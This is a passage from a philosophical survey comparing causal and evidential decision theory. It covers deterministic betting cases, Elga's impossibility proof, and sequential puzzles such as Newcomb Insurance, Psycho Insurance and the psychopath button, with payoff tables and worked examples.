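Some causalists agree with Ahmed about the bet and change their theory to fit. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* that an agent should ignore any outcome that she is certain would violate the laws. If P is true, the past and the laws guarantee that Alice takes Bet 2, so she can't lawfully win $10 on Bet 1 or lose $10 on Bet 2. This leaves a loss of $1 on Bet 1 and a gain of $1 on Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, every outcome is compatible with the laws, so the agent still takes both boxes.

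Ahmed argued in his 2014 article that a theory has to give weight to such outcomes to count as causal. Sandgren and Williamson deny this. On their view, Alice ignores the $10 because trying to win it would be futile, not because of the news value of her act.

In Kment's counterexample, someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60 per cent chance of landing tails. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true *and* it landed tails. Alice is certain that determinism is true. If she takes Bet 1, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40 per cent chance. If she takes Bet 2, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60 per cent chance.

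But the laws of nature allow her to win or lose either bet, depending on the coin, so she has nothing to ignore. The theory therefore values Bet 1 at 0.6p + 0.4 and Bet 2 at only 0.6p, so it ranks Bet 1 higher even though she is less likely to win it.

### Betting on the Laws

Schwarz thinks the real challenge to CDT is Ahmed's other case. A scientist is finishing a paper about a deterministic system of laws, L. She has excellent evidence for L, and her credence in L is 0.99. She must either affirm or deny L, and she cares only about stating the truth. It seems obvious that she should affirm L.

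The problem arises from combining CDT with Lewis's account of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. On that account, we keep the past as it was until just before the act and then suppose a small "miracle", an event that breaks the actual laws. So if L is true and the scientist affirms it, L would have been false if she had denied it, and her denial would have been true. If L is true and she denies it, L would have been false if she had affirmed it.

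| | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will affirm it | true statement | true statement |
| L is true and she will deny it | false statement | false statement |
| L is false | false statement | true statement |

The bottom row assumes that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did, which holds in nearly all such situations. Count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and let q be her credence that L is true and she will affirm it. Affirming then has an expected value of q and denying has q + 0.01, so denying has the higher value however she expects to act. The EDT formula gives affirming a value of 0.99 and denying 0.01, provided her choice is no evidence about L.

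In an earlier post, *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz imagines a colleague asking the scientist why she has denied a theory she believes. She would have to give the bizarre defence that, because she was going to deny the theory, it would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she could not have said anything true. The causalist can't easily defend the verdict here the way Weirich does for the bet on the past, because nothing in the case resembles a predictor who has rewarded one choice in advance. Causalists have mostly looked for a way to avoid the verdict.

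### Letting the past vary

Cian Dorr, a philosopher at New York University, rejects Lewis's miracles in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016). He argues that if someone had acted differently, the laws would still have held and history would have been different all the way back, though typically only very slightly until shortly before the act. On this view, if L is true, it would still have been true if the scientist had denied it, so she should affirm it. Alice should take Bet 2, because P would have been false if she had taken Bet 1.

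Ahmed objects that this is no longer causal decision theory, since the past depends on the act in a way that isn't causal. The objection is partly about what to call the theory. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that its earliest versions used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation. Schwarz would also prefer Dorr's version to EDT, but he thinks Ahmed has a point about what makes CDT attractive. If you lower your hand, nothing good happens as a result, and you don't enjoy the act itself, so it is hard to see why the act should count as good merely because the past would have been different without it.

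Williamson and Sandgren (2021) raise a more damaging objection in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. They change the scientist's question to whether the universe was ever in a certain state. She is nearly sure that it was, and she is convinced of determinism. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, she can reason about the past as she previously reasoned about the laws. Dorr's account therefore permits her to deny what she has every reason to believe.

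Schwarz's 2014 post describes a similar case, then a harder one that is also a problem for EDT. Suppose the scientist has strong evidence both for L and for a claim about the early universe, which together entail that she will accept their conjunction. If she rejects it, the conjunction must be false, so she is certain to speak truly. If she accepts it, she is only very likely to speak truly. EDT therefore favours rejecting a conjunction for which she has excellent evidence. Ahmed could accept this, since nobody who rejects the conjunction can be wrong. But it would then be harder for him to object that CDT leads people to deny well-supported theories.

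### Impossible worlds and the actual laws

Williamson and Sandgren want to keep both the past and the laws fixed. One way to do this, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, is to consider impossible worlds. These include worlds with our past and our laws in which the scientist does what the past and the laws rule out. Such a world should otherwise be as normal as possible. If L is true, it is still true in the nearest world where she denies it, so her denial would be false.

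Schwarz had considered outcomes of this kind in 2014 and was uneasy about them. If L, the past and the denial are all part of the outcome, the outcome is contradictory, and it is unclear how an agent should value it. As Kment explains, the repair is also not enough on its own to lead Alice to Bet 2. Williamson and Sandgren have to combine it with their earlier proposal about ignoring unlawful outcomes.

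Their other suggestion uses the ambiguity Schwarz found in "actual". When scientists debate the laws, they plausibly care about the laws of this world. If the scientist had denied L, some other laws would have held, but it would still have been true that *this* world obeys L. On that reading, her denial would have been false, so CDT favours affirming L.

This reading avoids impossible worlds but has its own problems. On many accounts of probability, a claim about one particular world is necessarily true or necessarily false, so it cannot have a credence of 0.99. Someone can also stipulate the other reading of the scientist's statement. Williamson and Sandgren reply that she would then face no genuine decision, because her act would affect which outcomes her options lead to.

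Gallow has since proposed another account of counterfactuals on which neither the initial conditions nor the laws would have been different. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz explains how it works and why he is not convinced.

### Joyce's review

Joyce argues in his review that the deterministic cases are not real decisions. Sandgren and Williamson quote him as writing that Alice would be engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". Joyce doesn't mean that determinism abolishes choice, since someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can think about whether it will rain and ignore what the laws determine her to do. Alice can't ignore this, because her winnings depend on it.

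Even so, Joyce defends Bet 1. According to Kment, he considers an agent who is highly confident, but not certain, that a deterministic law holds. If it holds, only one act is possible and she has nothing to decide. She should therefore evaluate her options on the assumption that it doesn't hold, and on that assumption Bet 1 is better. Schwarz reports that Joyce also ends up defending the denial of L, which the same reasoning supports because the denial is true if L is false.

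Kment thinks this reasoning goes wrong in a case with larger stakes. An agent is 99 per cent confident of determinism and must choose one of these bets:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | wins $1,000,000 | wins nothing |
| Bet on indeterminism | loses $1,000,000 | wins $1 |

If she considers only the right-hand column, she will risk a million dollars to win one dollar on something she thinks almost certainly false.

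Sandgren and Williamson argue that refusing to give advice is no better. They describe a case with an option that costs 100 under one deterministic hypothesis and pays 200 under another, while the alternative pays nothing under either. Barbara, who is practically certain of the first hypothesis, should clearly avoid the option, and Ian, who is practically certain of the second, should take it. Ahmed argues more generally that decision theory is supposed to apply to the choices people actually face, whether or not those choices are free in the sense that determinism would rule out.

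Schwarz is nevertheless tempted to say that there is no fact about what to do in either of Ahmed's cases, because the supposition that CDT requires is undefined there. This avoids the wrong answer, but he would have to give up his own judgement that the scientist should surely affirm L.

### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no "suppositional" decision theory gives both verdicts that causalists would like. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of a deterministic theory, you must say yes when asked whether it is true. The second is that you must take both boxes in a problem like Newcomb's. A suppositional theory evaluates each act by how likely the various outcomes are on the supposition that the agent performs it. EDT and the usual forms of CDT are all suppositional.

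The proof uses two problems with the same pair of acts. In the first, you raise your hand to bet on a deterministic theory D and keep it down to bet against D. The second concerns H, the claim that the past was of a kind that, given D, leads you to raise your hand.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a Newcomb problem in which raising your hand is one-boxing. Let your credence in D be 0.99 whichever act you suppose, so that you bet sensibly on D. If you raise your hand, D can be true only if H is true, so on that supposition your credence in H is at least 0.99. If you keep it down, D can be true only if H is false, so your credence in H is at most 0.01. Raising your hand is then worth at least $990,000 and keeping it down at most $11,000, so you one-box.

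Changing the numbers doesn't help. If supposing the two acts makes the bet on D better in the first problem, then supposing that you raise your hand must also make H more likely. One-boxing is then better whenever the sure prize is small enough compared with the million. According to *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, causalists must answer no to one of the questions or abandon suppositional theories.

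The proof gives no weight to impossible combinations, such as D and H both being true while your hand stays down. Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds allow such combinations, so the proof doesn't apply to their theory, but the theory must then allow contradictory outcomes. Kment in effect answers no to the second question. In his hybrid theory, an agent should follow EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't.

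This can make the advice change abruptly. Suppose an agent in the standard Newcomb problem has a credence of 0.5 that the box is full and trusts the predictor to be 99 per cent accurate. If she is certain that the past and the laws leave her a tiny chance of acting either way, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Once she becomes certain of determinism, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT gives. Kment thinks this abrupt change is reasonable, because each option should be assessed on the assumption that it is possible.

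### Fusco's answer

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts the proof but denies that it discredits CDT. She argues that an agent can start both problems with the same credences and end with different ones. As she becomes more confident about what she will do, she also becomes more confident that a good predictor foresaw it.

Fusco's example is a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75 per cent confident that she will stay there tonight. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he foresaw that she would stay, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if he foresaw that she would go. Given her current credences, staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, she becomes more confident that she will stay, and she stays.

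Now suppose she faces a Newcomb problem instead. She has an extra $20 in the bank if the predictor foresaw that she would stay, and $5 waits for her in Secaucus whatever he foresaw. Going is $5 better either way, so she goes. She started both problems with the same credences but chose differently. Fusco thinks a causalist can likewise become confident that she will raise her hand when she bets on D, and that she will keep it down in Elga's Newcomb problem.

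If an agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, her total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each. Keeping her hand down then dominates only if the sure $1,000 is more than the prize for a correct bet on D, so a causalist may raise her hand for a larger prize.

The New Jersey example works, but it isn't clear that the answer carries over to D. Suppose the agent has become almost certain that she will raise her hand, and so that H is true. Two-boxing in the other problem requires her to hold H fixed when she supposes that she keeps her hand down. If she also holds H fixed here, D must be false on that supposition, because D and H together entail that she raises her hand. A bet against D would then win. However long she deliberates, betting against D looks at least as good as betting on it. Fusco says her approach needn't settle whether the past or the laws would have been different if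 the agent had acted otherwise, but the bet on D seems to depend on the answer.

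## Newcomb Insurance, Psycho Insurance and the psychopath button

Ahmed's deterministic cases require an agent with unusual beliefs about the laws of nature. Two later cases, which Schwarz calls "two great puzzles", require only a reliable predictor and an agent who makes two choices in a row. Ahmed argues that a causalist can make a pair of choices that leaves her worse off, whatever the predictor foresaw, than another pair she could have made.

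### The could-have-done-better principle

Two-boxers point out that anyone who takes only the opaque box leaves $1,000 behind. According to Ahmed, this argument relies on the general principle that an option is irrational if you know that it leaves you worse off than some identifiable alternative would have. Because the alternative must be identifiable, the principle doesn't imply that buying a lottery ticket is irrational. The buyer may be almost sure that a different ticket would have been better, but she can't tell which one.

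Ahmed assumes that anyone who accepts this could-have-done-better principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences. A sequence would then be irrational if you know it leaves you worse off than another identifiable sequence would have. If CDT leads to sequences like that, causalists can't use the principle to defend two-boxing.

### Newcomb Insurance

The first stage is a Newcomb problem with smaller prizes. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor predicted one-boxing and nothing otherwise. At the second stage, before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

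| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

By the second stage the agent knows how many boxes she took. If she is more than 75 per cent confident that the predictor foresaw her choice, both theories favour betting "right". As Weirich explains, a causalist may therefore take both boxes, bet "right" and gain $25. One-boxing and betting "wrong" would have gained her $75 whatever the prediction was, and she could have worked this out in advance.

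An evidentialist takes one box and bets "right". With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, she can expect 0.99 × 125 − 0.01 × 75 = $123. But her plan also violates the principle for sequences, because two-boxing and betting "wrong" pays $50 more in both columns. Ahmed rejects the principle, so this isn't a problem for him. Newcomb Insurance therefore counts only against someone who accepts the principle for sequences, and gives nobody else a reason to prefer EDT.

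### Weirich's reply about control

Weirich would keep the principle for single choices and reject it for sequences. Ahmed doubts that a causalist has any reason to do this. Weirich's reason is that an agent directly controls the option she is choosing now, but controls a sequence only indirectly, by making each choice in it when the time comes. He concludes that we should compare an option with its alternatives, but judge a sequence by whether each choice in it was rational.

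The table shows that a causalist who expects to bet "right" never chooses an option that she knows to be worse than an alternative open to her at that moment. At the first stage, she compares a certain $25 from two-boxing with either $125 or −$75 from one-boxing. Once she has taken both boxes, she compares a certain $25 with either $175 or −$25. At each stage, neither option is better in both columns.

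This is a real motivation, and it fits the causalist's general view that an agent should hold fixed whatever she can't now affect. The drawback is that taking the same $25 can be rational or irrational depending on how the choices are divided up. If someone offered her all four plans as a single choice, the principle would rule out the plan that pays $25.

### Choosing a whole plan

CDT doesn't always lead to the $25. Suppose the agent will bet "right", and let p be her credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. One-boxing is then worth 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75, which is more than $25 if p is above a half. As she becomes confident that she will take one box, p rises and one-boxing looks better still. If she starts to expect to take both, p falls and two-boxing looks better.

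Each choice is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that it still looks best by CDT when she expects to make it. Under what Schwarz calls permissive CDT, she may settle on either. He prefers best-equilibrium CDT, under which she should settle on the equilibrium with the highest expected payoff given that she chooses it. Here that is one-boxing, and she leaves with $125 if the prediction is right.

Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds a third option at the first stage, letting a fair coin decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that the agent will toss the coin but not how it will land. Suppose she has to choose a whole plan at the start. Every plan with a "right" bet is worse in both columns than some plan with a "wrong" bet. If she settles on one-boxing and betting "wrong", she expects $75 but thinks two-boxing would have brought $175. If she settles on two-boxing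 and betting "wrong", she expects to lose $25 and thinks one-boxing would have brought $75. Only tossing the coin and betting "wrong" is stable, and it pays $75 on average.

An agent who can choose the whole plan therefore gets less than one who makes the choices separately and leaves with $125. Schwarz explains that the planner has worse options, because she can't settle on one-boxing and so the opaque box is full only half the time. With the box's contents held fixed, her plan is never worse. Both agents average $125 if the box is full, and if it is empty she averages $25 while the other loses $75. Ahmed has already rejected this kind of comparison in the standard Newcomb problem, so it is unlikely to persuade him here. Schwarz also concedes that best-equilibrium CDT violates the attractive principle that if you could rationally choose a plan, you could rationally carry it out step by step.

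### Psycho Insurance

The second puzzle comes from the chapter on Ramsey's thesis. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs her $1 if the predictor foresaw that she would press, and wins her $1 if he foresaw that she wouldn't. Before she learns the result, she can bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. She is confident that the predictor is accurate enough to make this a good bet.

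| | Predictor foresaw pressing | Predictor foresaw not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Suppose she expects to take the bet, and let q be her credence that the predictor foresaw pressing. Pressing loses $0.50 for certain. Not pressing is worth 0.5(1 − q) − 1.5q = 0.5 − 2q, which is worse if q is more than a half. CDT then seems to require her to press, take the bet and lose $0.50, although she could have done neither and lost nothing. Ahmed calls this a "diachronic Dutch book", a series of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss.

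Weirich describes the objection differently. His causalist declines to press the button and then takes the bet, although pressing without betting would pay $0.50 more in both columns. An evidentialist makes the same two choices, so in this form the objection counts no more against CDT than against EDT. Weirich again replies that dominance doesn't apply to sequences, especially when an earlier choice is evidence about the later one's outcome. The sure loss is harder for a causalist to dismiss, because an evidentialist avoids it.

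### Schwarz's answer

Schwarz asks when the agent's credence q is supposed to be above a half. It may be 0.7 when she starts deliberating, but it shouldn't stay there. If she becomes convinced that she won't press, she also becomes convinced that the predictor foresaw this. Assuming that the predictor can foresee even how indecision will end, Schwarz finds three apparent equilibria:

- She settles on pressing and expects to lose $0.50. Not pressing looks worse, at −$1.50.
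- She settles on not pressing and expects to gain $0.50. Pressing would lose $0.50.
- She stays evenly undecided and expects to break even on average. Either definite choice looks worse, at −$0.50.

Not pressing is the best of the three equilibria. Under best-equilibrium CDT, she should therefore not press and should take the bet, whatever credence she started with. These are also the right choices under EDT.

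The answer depends on her looking for the best equilibrium. If she only leaned towards whichever option looked better at each moment, a starting credence of 0.7 would lead her to press. Schwarz also ranks the equilibria by their expected payoff given that she chooses them, which is their news value in EDT. Ahmed could fairly say that this causalist relies on evidential reasoning to avoid the loss. But she uses news value only to choose among equilibria, so she still takes both boxes in the standard Newcomb problem, where one-boxing isn't an equilibrium.

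Permissive CDT seems to allow her to press and accept the loss, though Schwarz isn't sure. Pressing is an equilibrium only if she would have done worse by not pressing, which assumes that she would still have taken the bet. Schwarz compares her to a two-boxer who knows that the opaque box is empty. If the two-boxer had taken only that box, she would arguably still have known it was empty. Similarly, if an agent who is sure she will press had not pressed, she might have thought the predictor had made a mistake. She would then have declined the bet and lost nothing, so pressing wouldn't be an equilibrium. Schwarz says only that this view is defensible.

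Schwarz also checks whether she would abandon a plan made at the start. If the predictor can foresee how her indecision will end, she would plan to bet and then do so. If the predictor can't, she might plan not to bet and then change her mind after settling on not pressing. Schwarz doesn't consider this a serious problem, since under CDT a plan without the bet is never the best one.

### Later cases with a sure loss

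Schwarz's answer works because Psycho Insurance has a good equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes an offer that has none. A buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75 per cent accurate. Either box has an expected return of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT favours buying neither.

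At least one box is worth buying by the CDT formula. The seller must have filled at least one, so the buyer's credences that each box is full add up to at least 1. One credence must therefore be at least a half, which makes that box worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. But once the buyer decides to buy it, he thinks the other box would have been better.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The offer comes on Tuesday, and on Monday the buyer can pay $0.20 to avoid it. On Monday he expects to buy a box the next day and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. Weirich could still call the sequence rational because each choice follows CDT, but the buyer is paying to prevent a choice he would otherwise make himself.

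Remaining undecided doesn't help if the seller can also foresee how the indecision will end. Remaining undecided is then worth at most $0 on average, while one of the boxes still looks worth at least $0.50. In a later post, Schwarz acknowledges that some decision problems have no equilibrium of any kind and says he isn't sure what to say about them.

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents another costly sequence. An agent chooses box A, B or C, then may pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C or C for A. A predictor has left the box she will end up with empty. The next box in the cycle holds $100, and the one after that holds a bill for $100. Suppose she has chosen A and has credence x that she will keep it. Keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60, so CDT tells her to exchange it whatever x is. She then pays $60 for an empty box that she could have chosen for nothing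 at the start. Schwarz, in a reply to Gallow under his own post, calls the case "worrying". Gallow urges caution and argues that causalists can avoid the problem with a better account of when one decision is part of a larger one.

Evidentialists also change their minds between choices. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an evidentialist would pay beforehand to commit herself to one-boxing, but would take both boxes once she saw what they held. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this comparison but think their case is worse for CDT, because the evidentialist learns the contents between her choices, while in theirs nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday.

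They also cite Ahmed's point that a causalist who expects to pay to undo a purchase may not make it in the first place, and list his later manuscript *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* for comparison. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) shows more generally that, on the assumptions behind these charges against EDT and CDT, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar problem. Inconsistency over time alone therefore does not favour EDT, so Ahmed's argument has to rest on the sure losses.

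### The psychopath button

Unstable choices also arise in a single-stage case from the philosopher Andy Egan, which Ahmed discusses in chapter 3. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like this outcome unless she is one herself. She is confident that she isn't, but she believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, assigns pressing a value of −90 if she is a psychopath and 10 if she isn't, and doing nothing 0. By the CDT formula, she should press if her credence that she is a psychopath is below 0.1, but most people think she shouldn't press.

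Weirich suggests that causalists can separate evaluating an option from choosing it. Pressing the button has the higher expected value given what the agent believes now, but her choice can also take into account the expected value of pressing given that she presses, which is close to −90.

Ahmed argues that this leads to inconsistent preferences. Call the original button A. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but it costs 1 to press, and pressing it isn't evidence that the agent is a psychopath. The agent should prefer B to doing nothing. A causalist should also prefer A to B, because A has the same effects and costs less. Transitivity then requires her to prefer A to doing nothing, so she must either press A or have intransitive preferences.

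Weirich replies that changing the options can change the grounds for preferring one to another, so transitivity needn't hold across the three problems. Schwarz's numbers show how this could happen. In the choice between A and B, the agent presses A and becomes confident that she is a psychopath, so A is worth about −90. In the original problem, she should be 90 per cent confident that she will do nothing and 10 per cent confident that she will press. A is then worth 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Since A's value differs between the two problems, Ahmed can't combine the preferences as he does.

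Ahmed also asks how someone who is indifferent between two options could be 90 per cent confident of taking one of them without giving up her agency. Schwarz compares her to someone who has chosen between two equally good options and is now confident of acting on that choice, though still indifferent. He also allows that her agency may be reduced, and that some process below the level of reasoning may determine which option she takes.

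Joyce relies on a similar process in a 2018 chapter, which Gallow discusses. An agent must drink from one of two vials, and a predictor who is right 60 per cent of the time has poisoned the one she expected the agent to choose. For a tiny fee, the agent can let a coin decide. This raises the agent's chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent, because the predictor can't foresee the toss. CDT still forbids paying, since an undecided agent thinks each vial is equally likely to be safe and the coin costs money. Joyce's agent deliberates until she is equally likely to take either vial, then "picks" one without further reasoning.

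If she first decides whether to use the coin and only later chooses a vial, CDT favours paying. Joyce thinks that people who want to pay in the original case are confusing it with this one. Gallow doesn't see why the two should differ, since in both cases deliberation would end with her picking a vial that is more likely than not to kill her. He attributes the difference to the fact that CDT evaluates an agent's future choices as EDT would. The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday treats his own choice on Tuesday in the same way.
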